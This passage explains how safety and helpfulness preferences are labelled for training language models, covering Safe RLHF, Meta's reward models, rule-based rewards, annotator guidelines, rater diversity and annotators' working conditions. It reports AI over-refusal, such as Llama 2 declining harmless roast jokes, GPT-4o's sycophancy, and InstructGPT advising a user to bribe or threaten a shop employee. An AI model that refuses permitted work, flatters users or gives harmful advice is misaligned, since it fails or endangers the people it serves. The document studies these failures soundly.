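loss = −log sigmoid(C(worse) − C(better)) − log sigmoid(s(worse) × C(worse)) − log sigmoid(s(better) × C(better))

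Here "worse" means more harmful, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push the cost of every unsafe answer above zero and the cost of every safe answer below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. Rho and Lee's option to reject every answer works in much the same way.

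Suppose two answers both help a user plan a burglary, one in more detail. The table shows the loss for two sets of costs that rank the answers correctly.

| Cost of the detailed plan | Cost of the vaguer plan | Ranking term | Safety terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 1.31 + 2.13 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.05 + 0.13 | 0.49 |

The ranking term is the same in both rows because the gap is 1 in each. The safety terms make the loss high in the upper row because both unsafe answers there have costs on the safe side of zero. Training therefore raises both costs, and the policy later receives a penalty for either plan.

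The ranking term pushes down the cost of the vaguer plan in the upper row with a force of 0.27, because that plan is the less harmful of the two, while its own safety label pushes the cost up with a force of 0.88. At a cost of zero, the label would still push up with a force of 0.5, and the ranking term would push down with less than that as long as the order was right. For a single pair, then, being ranked less harmful can't move an unsafe answer's cost below zero, but a wrong safety label can.

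In the last stage, the policy learns to maximise its average helpfulness score while keeping its average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so developers don't have to fix the balance between helpfulness and cost in advance.

### What separate labels achieved

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. According to their annotators, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful, and its gains on the usual Elo scale imply that it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

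Other experiments in the study suggest which parts of the design mattered. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less. Seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier. A cost model trained only to classify answers as safe or unsafe, without rankings, was also much less effective. Rankings distinguish between answers with the same label, so training can still push the policy toward safer answers when all its answers are safe or all are unsafe.

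Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on three starting models. The trained model's win rate against its starting model was 3 to 6 percentage points higher on helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points higher on harmlessness with separate labels than with a single preference. They also changed the training algorithm, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

A harmful-answer rate doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score 0%. The helpfulness ratings partly protect against that outcome, but they don't count refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

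Designers also have to choose the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets it at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model already had a low average cost. Limits chosen this way depend more on what each model can easily achieve than on how much harm is tolerable.

The limit on cost also applies only to the average across answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 9, the average is 0, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are far over the border between safe and harmful. The helpfulness model makes the cost model's mistakes more dangerous because it was trained to score the fuller reply higher, even when the request came from a would-be serial killer. The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round of Safe RLHF, but only about 85%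 in the later rounds, when the prompts included new red-team attacks.

### Two reward models at Meta

Meta separated helpfulness from safety at about the same time, on a much larger scale. For the safety data described in *Llama 2*, annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safest answer under written guidelines. Meta left out any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer.

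Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It reasoned that a single model would have to learn both which answer was better and whether the prompt was an attack. The results support the split more clearly for helpfulness. The helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, against 56.2% for the safety model. On safety comparisons, the safety model led by less, 64.5% to 62.8%.

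The safe-or-unsafe labels had a larger effect. Meta added a term for them to the safety model's loss, as Dai and colleagues did for their cost model. This raised the share of unsafe answers that the model recognised from 73.0% to 90.4%, but raised its accuracy at ranking pairs only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A reward model can evidently become much better at recognising harm while improving little at comparing answers, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

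During policy training, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Of the answers that scored below that cutoff, 89% were unsafe, but the cutoff missed 45% of the unsafe answers.

An answer's reward could depend heavily on the tags. In one of Meta's examples, an answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt were untagged, the rule would base the reward on the helpfulness score alone.

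Meta trained six versions of the model to measure how safety data affects its behaviour. Each version used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, but the number of safety examples ranged from zero to about 100,000. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which the model was trained to score well on, so the averages partly measure how well that training worked.

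Over-refusal increased with the amount of safety data, both on ordinary prompts and on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts, but it refused the dangerous-looking ones much more often. An average over ordinary prompts therefore does not show the loss of helpfulness on some harmless requests. For example, when a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the version trained with 10% of the safety data wrote them and added a caution. The 25% version lectured the user and offered milder jokes, and the 50% version offered no jokes.

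### Pairs constructed for contrast

A developer can generate both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt instead of waiting for annotators to find them. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA's December 2025 report on an open model, describes two kinds of pair.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Useful and safe | A needless refusal |

Five open models generated the candidate answers, and an automatic classifier checked which were safe. For each prompt, NVIDIA then paired a randomly selected chosen answer with a randomly selected rejected one. The way each pair is built determines which answer is labeled as better, so nobody has to rank two bad answers.

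The lower row keeps the reward model from preferring refusals whatever the prompt. Many of the safe answers to harmful prompts are likely to be refusals, so a reward model trained only on pairs with harmful prompts could get most of them right that way. In an equal mixture of the two kinds of pairs, the same preference would be right about half the time, no better than guessing. To do better, the reward model has to take the prompt into account.

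Drawing the chosen and rejected answers from the same five models should stop the reward model from identifying the chosen answer by one model's style. But NVIDIA produced the needless refusals with templates, so the reward model might still learn to penalise the templates' wording and miss needless refusals phrased differently.

NVIDIA mixed these pairs with HelpSteer3 and comparisons from a public chatbot site to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores two answers. The model's accuracy on general tests improved steadily during training, but because it was trained on the whole mixture, this doesn't show how much the safety pairs contributed.

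*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides more direct evidence on what a safe answer should contain by comparing safety examples whose answers state a refusal, give reasons, or do both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with test prompts after training on 1,024 such examples. AdvBench and Malicious contain harmful prompts, while XSTest and OKTest contain safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

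| Answers in the safety data | AdvBench | Malicious | XSTest, safe prompts | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 1% | 0% | 24% | 26% |
| Reasons only | 3% | 1% | 71% | 64% |
| Both | 0% | 2% | 36% | 36% |

Giving reasons without a set refusal nearly tripled compliance with the safe XSTest prompts and barely changed compliance with harmful ones. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 1,024, compliance with the safe prompts fell from 48% to 24% if the answers contained only refusals, but stayed at 71% if they contained only reasons. A model can easily overgeneralise a fixed phrase, whereas reasons refer to something in the request. The experiment varied the wording of safety answers and did not test preference pairs, but developers who construct pairs also have to choose between set refusals and reasons when they write the preferred answer.

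Meta's safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% when both were safe. Constructed pairs resemble the first group, so they can teach a reward model where the border between safe and unsafe answers is, but offer little help in choosing the better of two acceptable answers. In these pairs, that border depends on the classifier and on whoever sorted the prompts into harmful and safe. If the classifier is wrong, its error becomes a label that no annotator has checked. Requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe, such as the one about Ponzi schemes, fit neither row of NVIDIA's design.

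A developer can also penalise refusals during policy training. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from an open Skywork reward model with a judgment by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The instructions for GPT-5-mini include a five-point refusal scale, from a direct answer to a response that moralises, blocks even safe related requests or ends the conversation.

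### Labels from principles and rules

Written instructions can replace much of the annotators' judgment. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model applies a list of written principles to generate training data, including comparisons. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what harm is. Such a principle also has the weakness of the original ranking, because it still favors one answer when both are harmful.

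In one OpenAI experiment, some human annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing this kind of problem usually means relabelling the data or collecting more.

Mu and colleagues instead wrote a policy that sorts requests by subject and assigns each type one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal suited to the situation, or compliance. They broke the policy down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The policy is then trained on

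total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

The weights were fitted to synthetic rankings. For a request that the model should refuse, a typical set of responses contained one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a burglary plan 3 and any refusal 1. The rules have weights of −3 for forbidden content, 1 for a clear refusal and −1.5 for criticising the user, and the grader is certain whether each is present. The plan then totals 0, a plain refusal 2 and a scolding refusal 0.5. The rules move both refusals above the plan and put the scolding refusal below the plain one. They feed directly into the reward, so no reward model has to learn them from pairs of responses.

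To judge the method, Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness in one score, which is high only when both are. A model trained with the rules scored 97.1, one trained with human safety labels 91.7, and one trained for helpfulness alone 95.8. By this measure, using human safety labels was worse than using none. The model trained with the rules was about as safe as the one trained with human labels, but it refused far fewer safe prompts. The rules presumably had an advantage because they contained the policy that defined a correct response.

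The method needs few human labels, as the researchers labelled only 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. But it needs a capable grader. The largest model tested judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged 43.8% correctly, which is worse than chance.

The designers now make nearly all the judgments, including which requests to refuse and how warmly to apologise. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already settled the policy, and do not study how they should do so. Editing a rule is much quicker than relabelling a dataset, but a bad rule affects every answer it covers. If the designers had written "give the US hotline number", the grader would have repeated the annotators' mistake consistently.

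### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness must trade off

If being helpful means doing whatever the user asks, it conflicts with being harmless whenever the request is harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this and give the example of step-by-step instructions for killing someone. They object when researchers use the same conflict to excuse a model that refuses a harmless question because it mentions a religion. They blame such refusals on flawed data, crude objectives, and developers who leave ethical questions until the last stages of training.

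Whether a model has to refuse more harmless requests in order to refuse more harmful ones depends on how well it can tell the two apart. Changing the cutoff of a medical test trades missed cases for false alarms, but a better test can reduce both.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures how often 21 models refuse harmless prompts and how often they comply with harmful ones, and finds almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Airavata did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

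The correlation is weak evidence against a trade-off. With only 21 models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Differences in quality between the models could also hide a real trade-off within each model, if good developers reduce both errors and poor ones reduce neither.

Experiments that change the training of one model are more informative, but their results are mixed. Meta's model refused more borderline prompts as its safety data grew, which is consistent with a trade-off. But in *Refuse without Refusal*, changing only the form of the safety answers removed more than half of the failures to answer safe XSTest prompts, while compliance with harmful prompts rose by no more than two percentage points. OpenAI's rules also reduced over-refusal without a marked loss of safety. Much of the trade-off in earlier models therefore seems to have come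 from how developers built the data.

People with different intentions can send identical requests. An investor and a fraudster might both ask how a Ponzi scheme works, and no label on the prompt can tell them apart. But a model can answer part of a request. *FalseReject* (2025) scores answers as direct refusals, safe partial help or full compliance, and counts partial help as a success on harmful prompts. Explaining why Ponzi schemes collapse and how to recognise one would give the investor most of what they need and the fraudster very little.

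## Who does the ranking and what they are told

A change in annotators' instructions can reverse a label. Suppose one answer explains how to shoplift and another declines to help. An annotator told to put helpfulness first should choose the explanation, and one told to put harmlessness first should choose the refusal. Labels also depend on the annotators themselves, who may disagree about religion or politics, and on whether they have enough time and training to apply the instructions.

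### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who understood the preferences of different groups and could recognise harmful text. They screened applicants in four ways:

- **Flagging:** how often the applicant and the researchers agreed on which texts were sensitive.
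- **Ranking:** how often they agreed on which answers were better.
- **Writing:** how well the applicant answered sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7.
- **Range:** the topics and cultural groups for which the applicant felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. They used the fourth test because they could not legally hire by demographic group. The agreement tests favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did.

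Nineteen contractors later answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and 89% had a university degree.

### Helpfulness first in training, harmlessness first in testing

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

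The instructions in Ouyang and colleagues' appendix are for the final evaluation. Under these rules, a helpful answer addresses what the user meant to ask, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful answer does not invent details or accept a false premise. A harmless answer avoids abuse, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity, among other things.

When these aims conflict, annotators should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should choose the more helpful one only if it meets three conditions:

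- It is much more helpful than the other answer.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The subject is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice, therapy or a loan application.

If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or record a tie if they can't tell. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

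By these rules, a polite refusal should normally rank above a set of shoplifting tips, because the tips promote illegal activity. The training priorities favored the tips, so OpenAI was testing its models against a different standard from the one it had used to train them.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and said the evaluation reflected what they really cared about. To put harmlessness first in training, they would have had to decide which requests the model should refuse. The right decision varies between products, and they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests, a problem later developers did run into.

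### What the priorities did to the answers

One published example is a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The original GPT-3 produced more questions instead of an answer, including one about winning back a former girlfriend. InstructGPT's answer included a caveat that no method was guaranteed, followed by practical suggestions such as bribing or threatening an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this answer to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. They picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such answers occurred, but they also report that the models followed harmful instructions in most cases.

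A test of toxic language fits the same explanation. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because the model had become better at doing what users asked, whether or not the request was a good one.

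The annotators' instructions may not be the only reason the model learned to follow requests. The contractors' written demonstrations also taught it to do so, and Ouyang and colleagues did not compare models trained under different instructions. Anthropic's separate comparisons of helpfulness and harm come closer to a direct test. They produced reward models with opposite preferences, but the prompts differed as well as the instructions.

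Smaller instructions may also have affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators favoured cautious answers and that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

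"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" attributes InstructGPT's tendency to accept false premises to the choice of prompts. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so annotators had few chances to reward an answer that rejected one, whatever their instructions said about truthfulness.

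OpenAI also stopped asking annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guesswork about how a customer would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

### Newer guidance on accuracy, warmth and flattery

The instructions given to raters can limit the accuracy of their labels. Fortune (2023) reported that Google told the people who rated Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. Google also told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, Bard's answer to a question about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google classed the error as minor.

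That is reasonable for the date of a film, but Google also asked raters, in its training documents, to assess Bard's recommended doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A rater could follow the instructions and still approve a dangerous dose.

The magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from the data company Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, with rules on medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. Futurism reports that Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary to train models including Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic took a different approach for its 2022 dataset, letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harm.

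OpenAI now publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. The April 2025 version uses a request for help in harming someone to show that general goals such as helpfulness and harm prevention can conflict (OpenAI, 2025). It therefore gives specific instructions, each with a level of authority. The model should obey users and developers unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or extra caution. InstructGPT's training labels were based on a much simpler rule that put one goal above the others.

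Recent guidance also covers the model's manner. According to the leaked documents that Cox obtained in 2026, OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides. One guide also asked for a style that was "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Annotators therefore have to decide when warmth becomes flattery, and conscientious annotators could easily disagree.

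Developers may need to spell out these preferences because people may not share them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people without giving them guidelines on what makes an answer good. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's score, although refusals lowered it more. A reward model trained on such ratings alone would probably learn to give lower scores to answers that remind users they are talking to a machine.

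A written rule has little effect if the training signal comes from people who have never read it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Those users were in effect annotators with no instructions. OpenAI later said that changes of this kind had made the model more flattering.

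### What the agreement figures measure

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, and researchers comparing summaries in an earlier OpenAI project had agreed on 73%. OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, whose labels it did not use for training. This group did not take the screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why the unscreened group agreed more often.

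OpenAI's reward models were almost as accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels they had not seen (69.6%) as of those they had trained on (72.4%). This suggests that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared, not just the habits of a few individuals. The held-out contractors also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did.

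Neither result shows that the wider public would agree with the contractors. The contractors did the same kind of paid work for the same company, mostly in English, and OpenAI's researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. Instructions can also raise agreement without making the labels more representative of the public's views. If OpenAI had told everyone to pick the shorter answer, for example, agreement would have been close to 100%.

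An agreement rate also can't distinguish mistakes from differences in values. Consider two simplified ways to get a figure of 72.6%:

- **Mistakes:** everyone has the same preferences, but each person independently mislabels 16.4% of pairs.
- **Different values:** nobody makes mistakes, but 16.4% of annotators hold the opposite preference on every pair.

In both cases, the chance that two random annotators agree is 0.836² + 0.164², or about 0.726. Both cases produce the same 84% majority in the labels, so the Bradley-Terry loss would give the preferred answer the same score advantage, about 1.63. In the first case, the reward model has recovered a preference that everyone shares, while in the second it has learned the majority's preference and treated the minority's as noise.

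To separate these cases, a developer needs several people's labels for the same pair, repeated labels from the same person, or the labelers' reasons for their choices. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label, because more would have cost too much.

### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to show how much the results depend on who gives the feedback. They recruited English-speaking participants born in 75 countries through the research platform Prolific, including samples matched to the UK and US populations by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and values before talking to the models, so each rating can be linked to an anonymised profile.

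For the PRISM dataset, researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

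Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers are important, giving these qualities average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread widely across the scale.

Different groups also ranked the models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, since even random samples of 100 participants differed considerably over which of the top ten models was best.

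Models' ratings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly on open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. But subject didn't account for all the disagreement, as Kirk and colleagues found that personal differences in preference persisted even when people asked the same thing. One cluster of near-identical prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

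In another experiment, researchers let a small group choose its highest-rated model, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly. An all-male group tended to pick a worse model for everyone else. Models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the US population at least as well on average as those chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but this average hid the fact that non-white participants were worse off.

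No model was the top choice for a majority of people. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the top rating when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's participants are more often white, Western and educated than the world's population, and all speak English. The models' answers were limited to about 50 words, so the ratings provide little evidence about longer explanations.

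### Community Alignment and the range of answers

Recruiting a more varied group of people doesn't help if they all see similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, showed this with a survey of 15,000 people. The survey company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

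Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most requests, the researchers wrote or edited three of the answers to differ along one of two dimensions from research on global values. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from economic and physical security to self-expression. Two answers represented opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth was a default answer from a Llama model.

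In every country, people's choices were spread across both dimensions, so a national average would hide much of the variation. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

When a model wrote four answers independently, on average 15% of the sets included an answer with a traditional outlook and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

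To test whether this variety helps training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted a given set of values. They then tuned Llama models on those choices. Models tuned on PRISM's original answers beat the untuned models on the target values in only about half of comparisons. Models tuned on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, the experiment shows how much a model can learn from each set of answers, not how well the tuned models would please people.

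Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a much larger dataset labelled by people.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
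| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Because prompts are shared, researchers can see whether annotators disagree about an individual comparison, which they can't do with only one label per pair. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choices. One wrote that the chosen answer gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. Such explanations help distinguish considered preferences from careless clicks. But Community Alignment covers fewer countries than PRISM, and only 2,215 of its annotators belong to the groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

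### Dialect and political leanings

Reward models can also favour some dialects over others. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' choices matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American Language texts. The models often scored these texts lower than the mainstream versions, and favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American Language.

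In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, then compared the models' scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, showed a similar bias, which was stronger in larger models.

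Annotators may have contributed to both patterns, but neither study shows that they caused them. A reward model starts as a language model and keeps associations from its original training text. A dataset of true and false statements may also contain unintended political associations, and a set of harmful requests may mention some religions more than others. Hiring a more balanced group of annotators would not remove bias from these sources.

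### When averaging hides a disagreement

When two annotators disagree, at least one has made an error if the facts or the instructions settle the question. If an annotator misreads a date and rewards an answer that gets it wrong, extra labels from careful people should outvote the mistake. The disagreement reflects different values if both annotators understand the answers and would keep their choices after hearing each other's reasons. Extra labels then show how many people are in each group, but they don't make either group wrong.

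Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If annotators favour the secular reply by 60% to 40%, the two replies' scores differ by 0.41. If the starting policy gives each reply half the time, perfect optimisation with β at 0.1 makes it give the secular reply 98% of the time, leaving 2% for the reply that 40% of annotators preferred.

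A developer's instructions also determine which disagreements over values the dataset preserves and which count as labeling errors. A labeler who thinks adults should get whatever information they request might choose the shoplifting tips. That choice was correct under InstructGPT's training instructions but would be a mistake under its evaluation instructions, which would require the labeler to choose the refusal.

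Recording everyone's preferences doesn't settle how a model should behave. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that conflict with the interests of others or that are bad for themselves, such as a chatbot that seems human. They recommend that developers be open about disagreements before combining the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving members of a minority group more weight when a text particularly affects them, or training models that can adapt to different groups. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's profiles in experiments on tuning models to individual users.

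### Reading disturbing material

Much of the reporting on how labelling harms workers concerns jobs other than ranking answers. The best-known account is Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which covers workers at the outsourcing company Sama who labelled examples of toxic text. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could filter such text for ChatGPT, rather than to train its reward model.

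Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job posing as characters in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. Neither job produced preference pairs, but the companies that supply this kind of labour may also recruit people to write prompts and judge answers.

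Red-teaming exposes people to similar material because they have to ask the model for it. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes lawsuits by US workers against Scale AI. The workers say they had to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as how to poison someone or commit suicide, without adequate safeguards. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases, but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive content in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

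People who rank responses to ordinary users' requests may also see disturbing content. According to The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*, which summarises a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, contractors for Microsoft's Copilot see two generated images and choose the one that better follows the user's prompt. Some requests involved sexually suggestive images of girls or content promoting anorexia. The contractors' job was to judge quality, not moderate the images. The article includes no response from Microsoft.

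Reviewers who judge only quality have to choose one image even when neither should exist. An option to reject both would keep these forced choices out of the training data, but reviewers would still have to see the images.

### Pay, time limits and unclear rules

For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers interviewed more than 50 contractors for Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them wrote prompts or evaluated answers, so their work was much closer to preference labelling than the Kenyan jobs were. Some also had to identify violent or otherwise inappropriate responses.

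*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, gives figures on pay and training from a survey of 160 US data workers. A branch of the union ran the survey with the campaign group TechEquity. Both organizations want better conditions for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The respondents also included people who rate search results, so the figures don't describe preference annotators alone.

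The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. Someone with that pay and those hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

Accounts from other sources show how much pay varies:

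| Work | Pay |
|---|---|
| Some tasks on Remotasks, a Scale AI platform (Dawn) | About 1 US cent for a task that can take hours |
| Rating answers for PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | £9 an hour |
| Comparing answers for Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | $28 to $90 an hour, by country and education |
| Expert work for Outlier (Dawn) | $30 to $50 an hour |

Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. This is hard to reconcile with the account of one-cent tasks, and AFP's report doesn't resolve the contradiction.

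Low pay and time limits can also affect the labels. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task told the Communications Workers of America that the target was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are opinions, not measurements of accuracy, but an annotator with too little time to check a claim has to rely on features that are quick to judge, such as fluency and apparent confidence. Payment per task adds to the pressure, because annotators who read faster earn more per hour.

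Some annotators value the work. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that the income from Outlier was "incredibly helpful". Most of Partika's projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, and Partika could work in half-hour blocks between other jobs. The work involved reading anonymised conversations with chatbots and rating the answers against written criteria.

InstructGPT's contractors were more satisfied than the workers in the union's survey. All 19 who answered OpenAI's questionnaire said its instructions were clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. The respondents were volunteers answering their client, so the results may be too favorable. But Ouyang and colleagues had kept the team small so that researchers could train the contractors, answer their questions and correct confusing instructions. They accepted that such a small group would not represent the people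 who would use the model.

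## Misleading labels: errors, flattery, length and false confidence

Annotators in a hurry sometimes click on the wrong answer. If these mistakes are random, enough correct labels will outweigh them. But many errors are systematic. People who can't check a claim tend to trust the answer that sounds more confident, and people with an opinion tend to like answers that share it. Collecting more labels from the same people then only reinforces the wrong preference in the reward model.

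Researchers call both kinds of error "label noise", meaning labels that don't match the judgment the dataset's makers wanted to record. The term doesn't cover legitimate differences of opinion.

### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B, and a fault in the annotation software reverses 25% of the labels at random. Out of 100 labels, 90 should favour A. On average, the fault leaves 67.5 of those unchanged and turns 2.5 of the 10 labels for B into labels for A, so the observed share for A is 70%.

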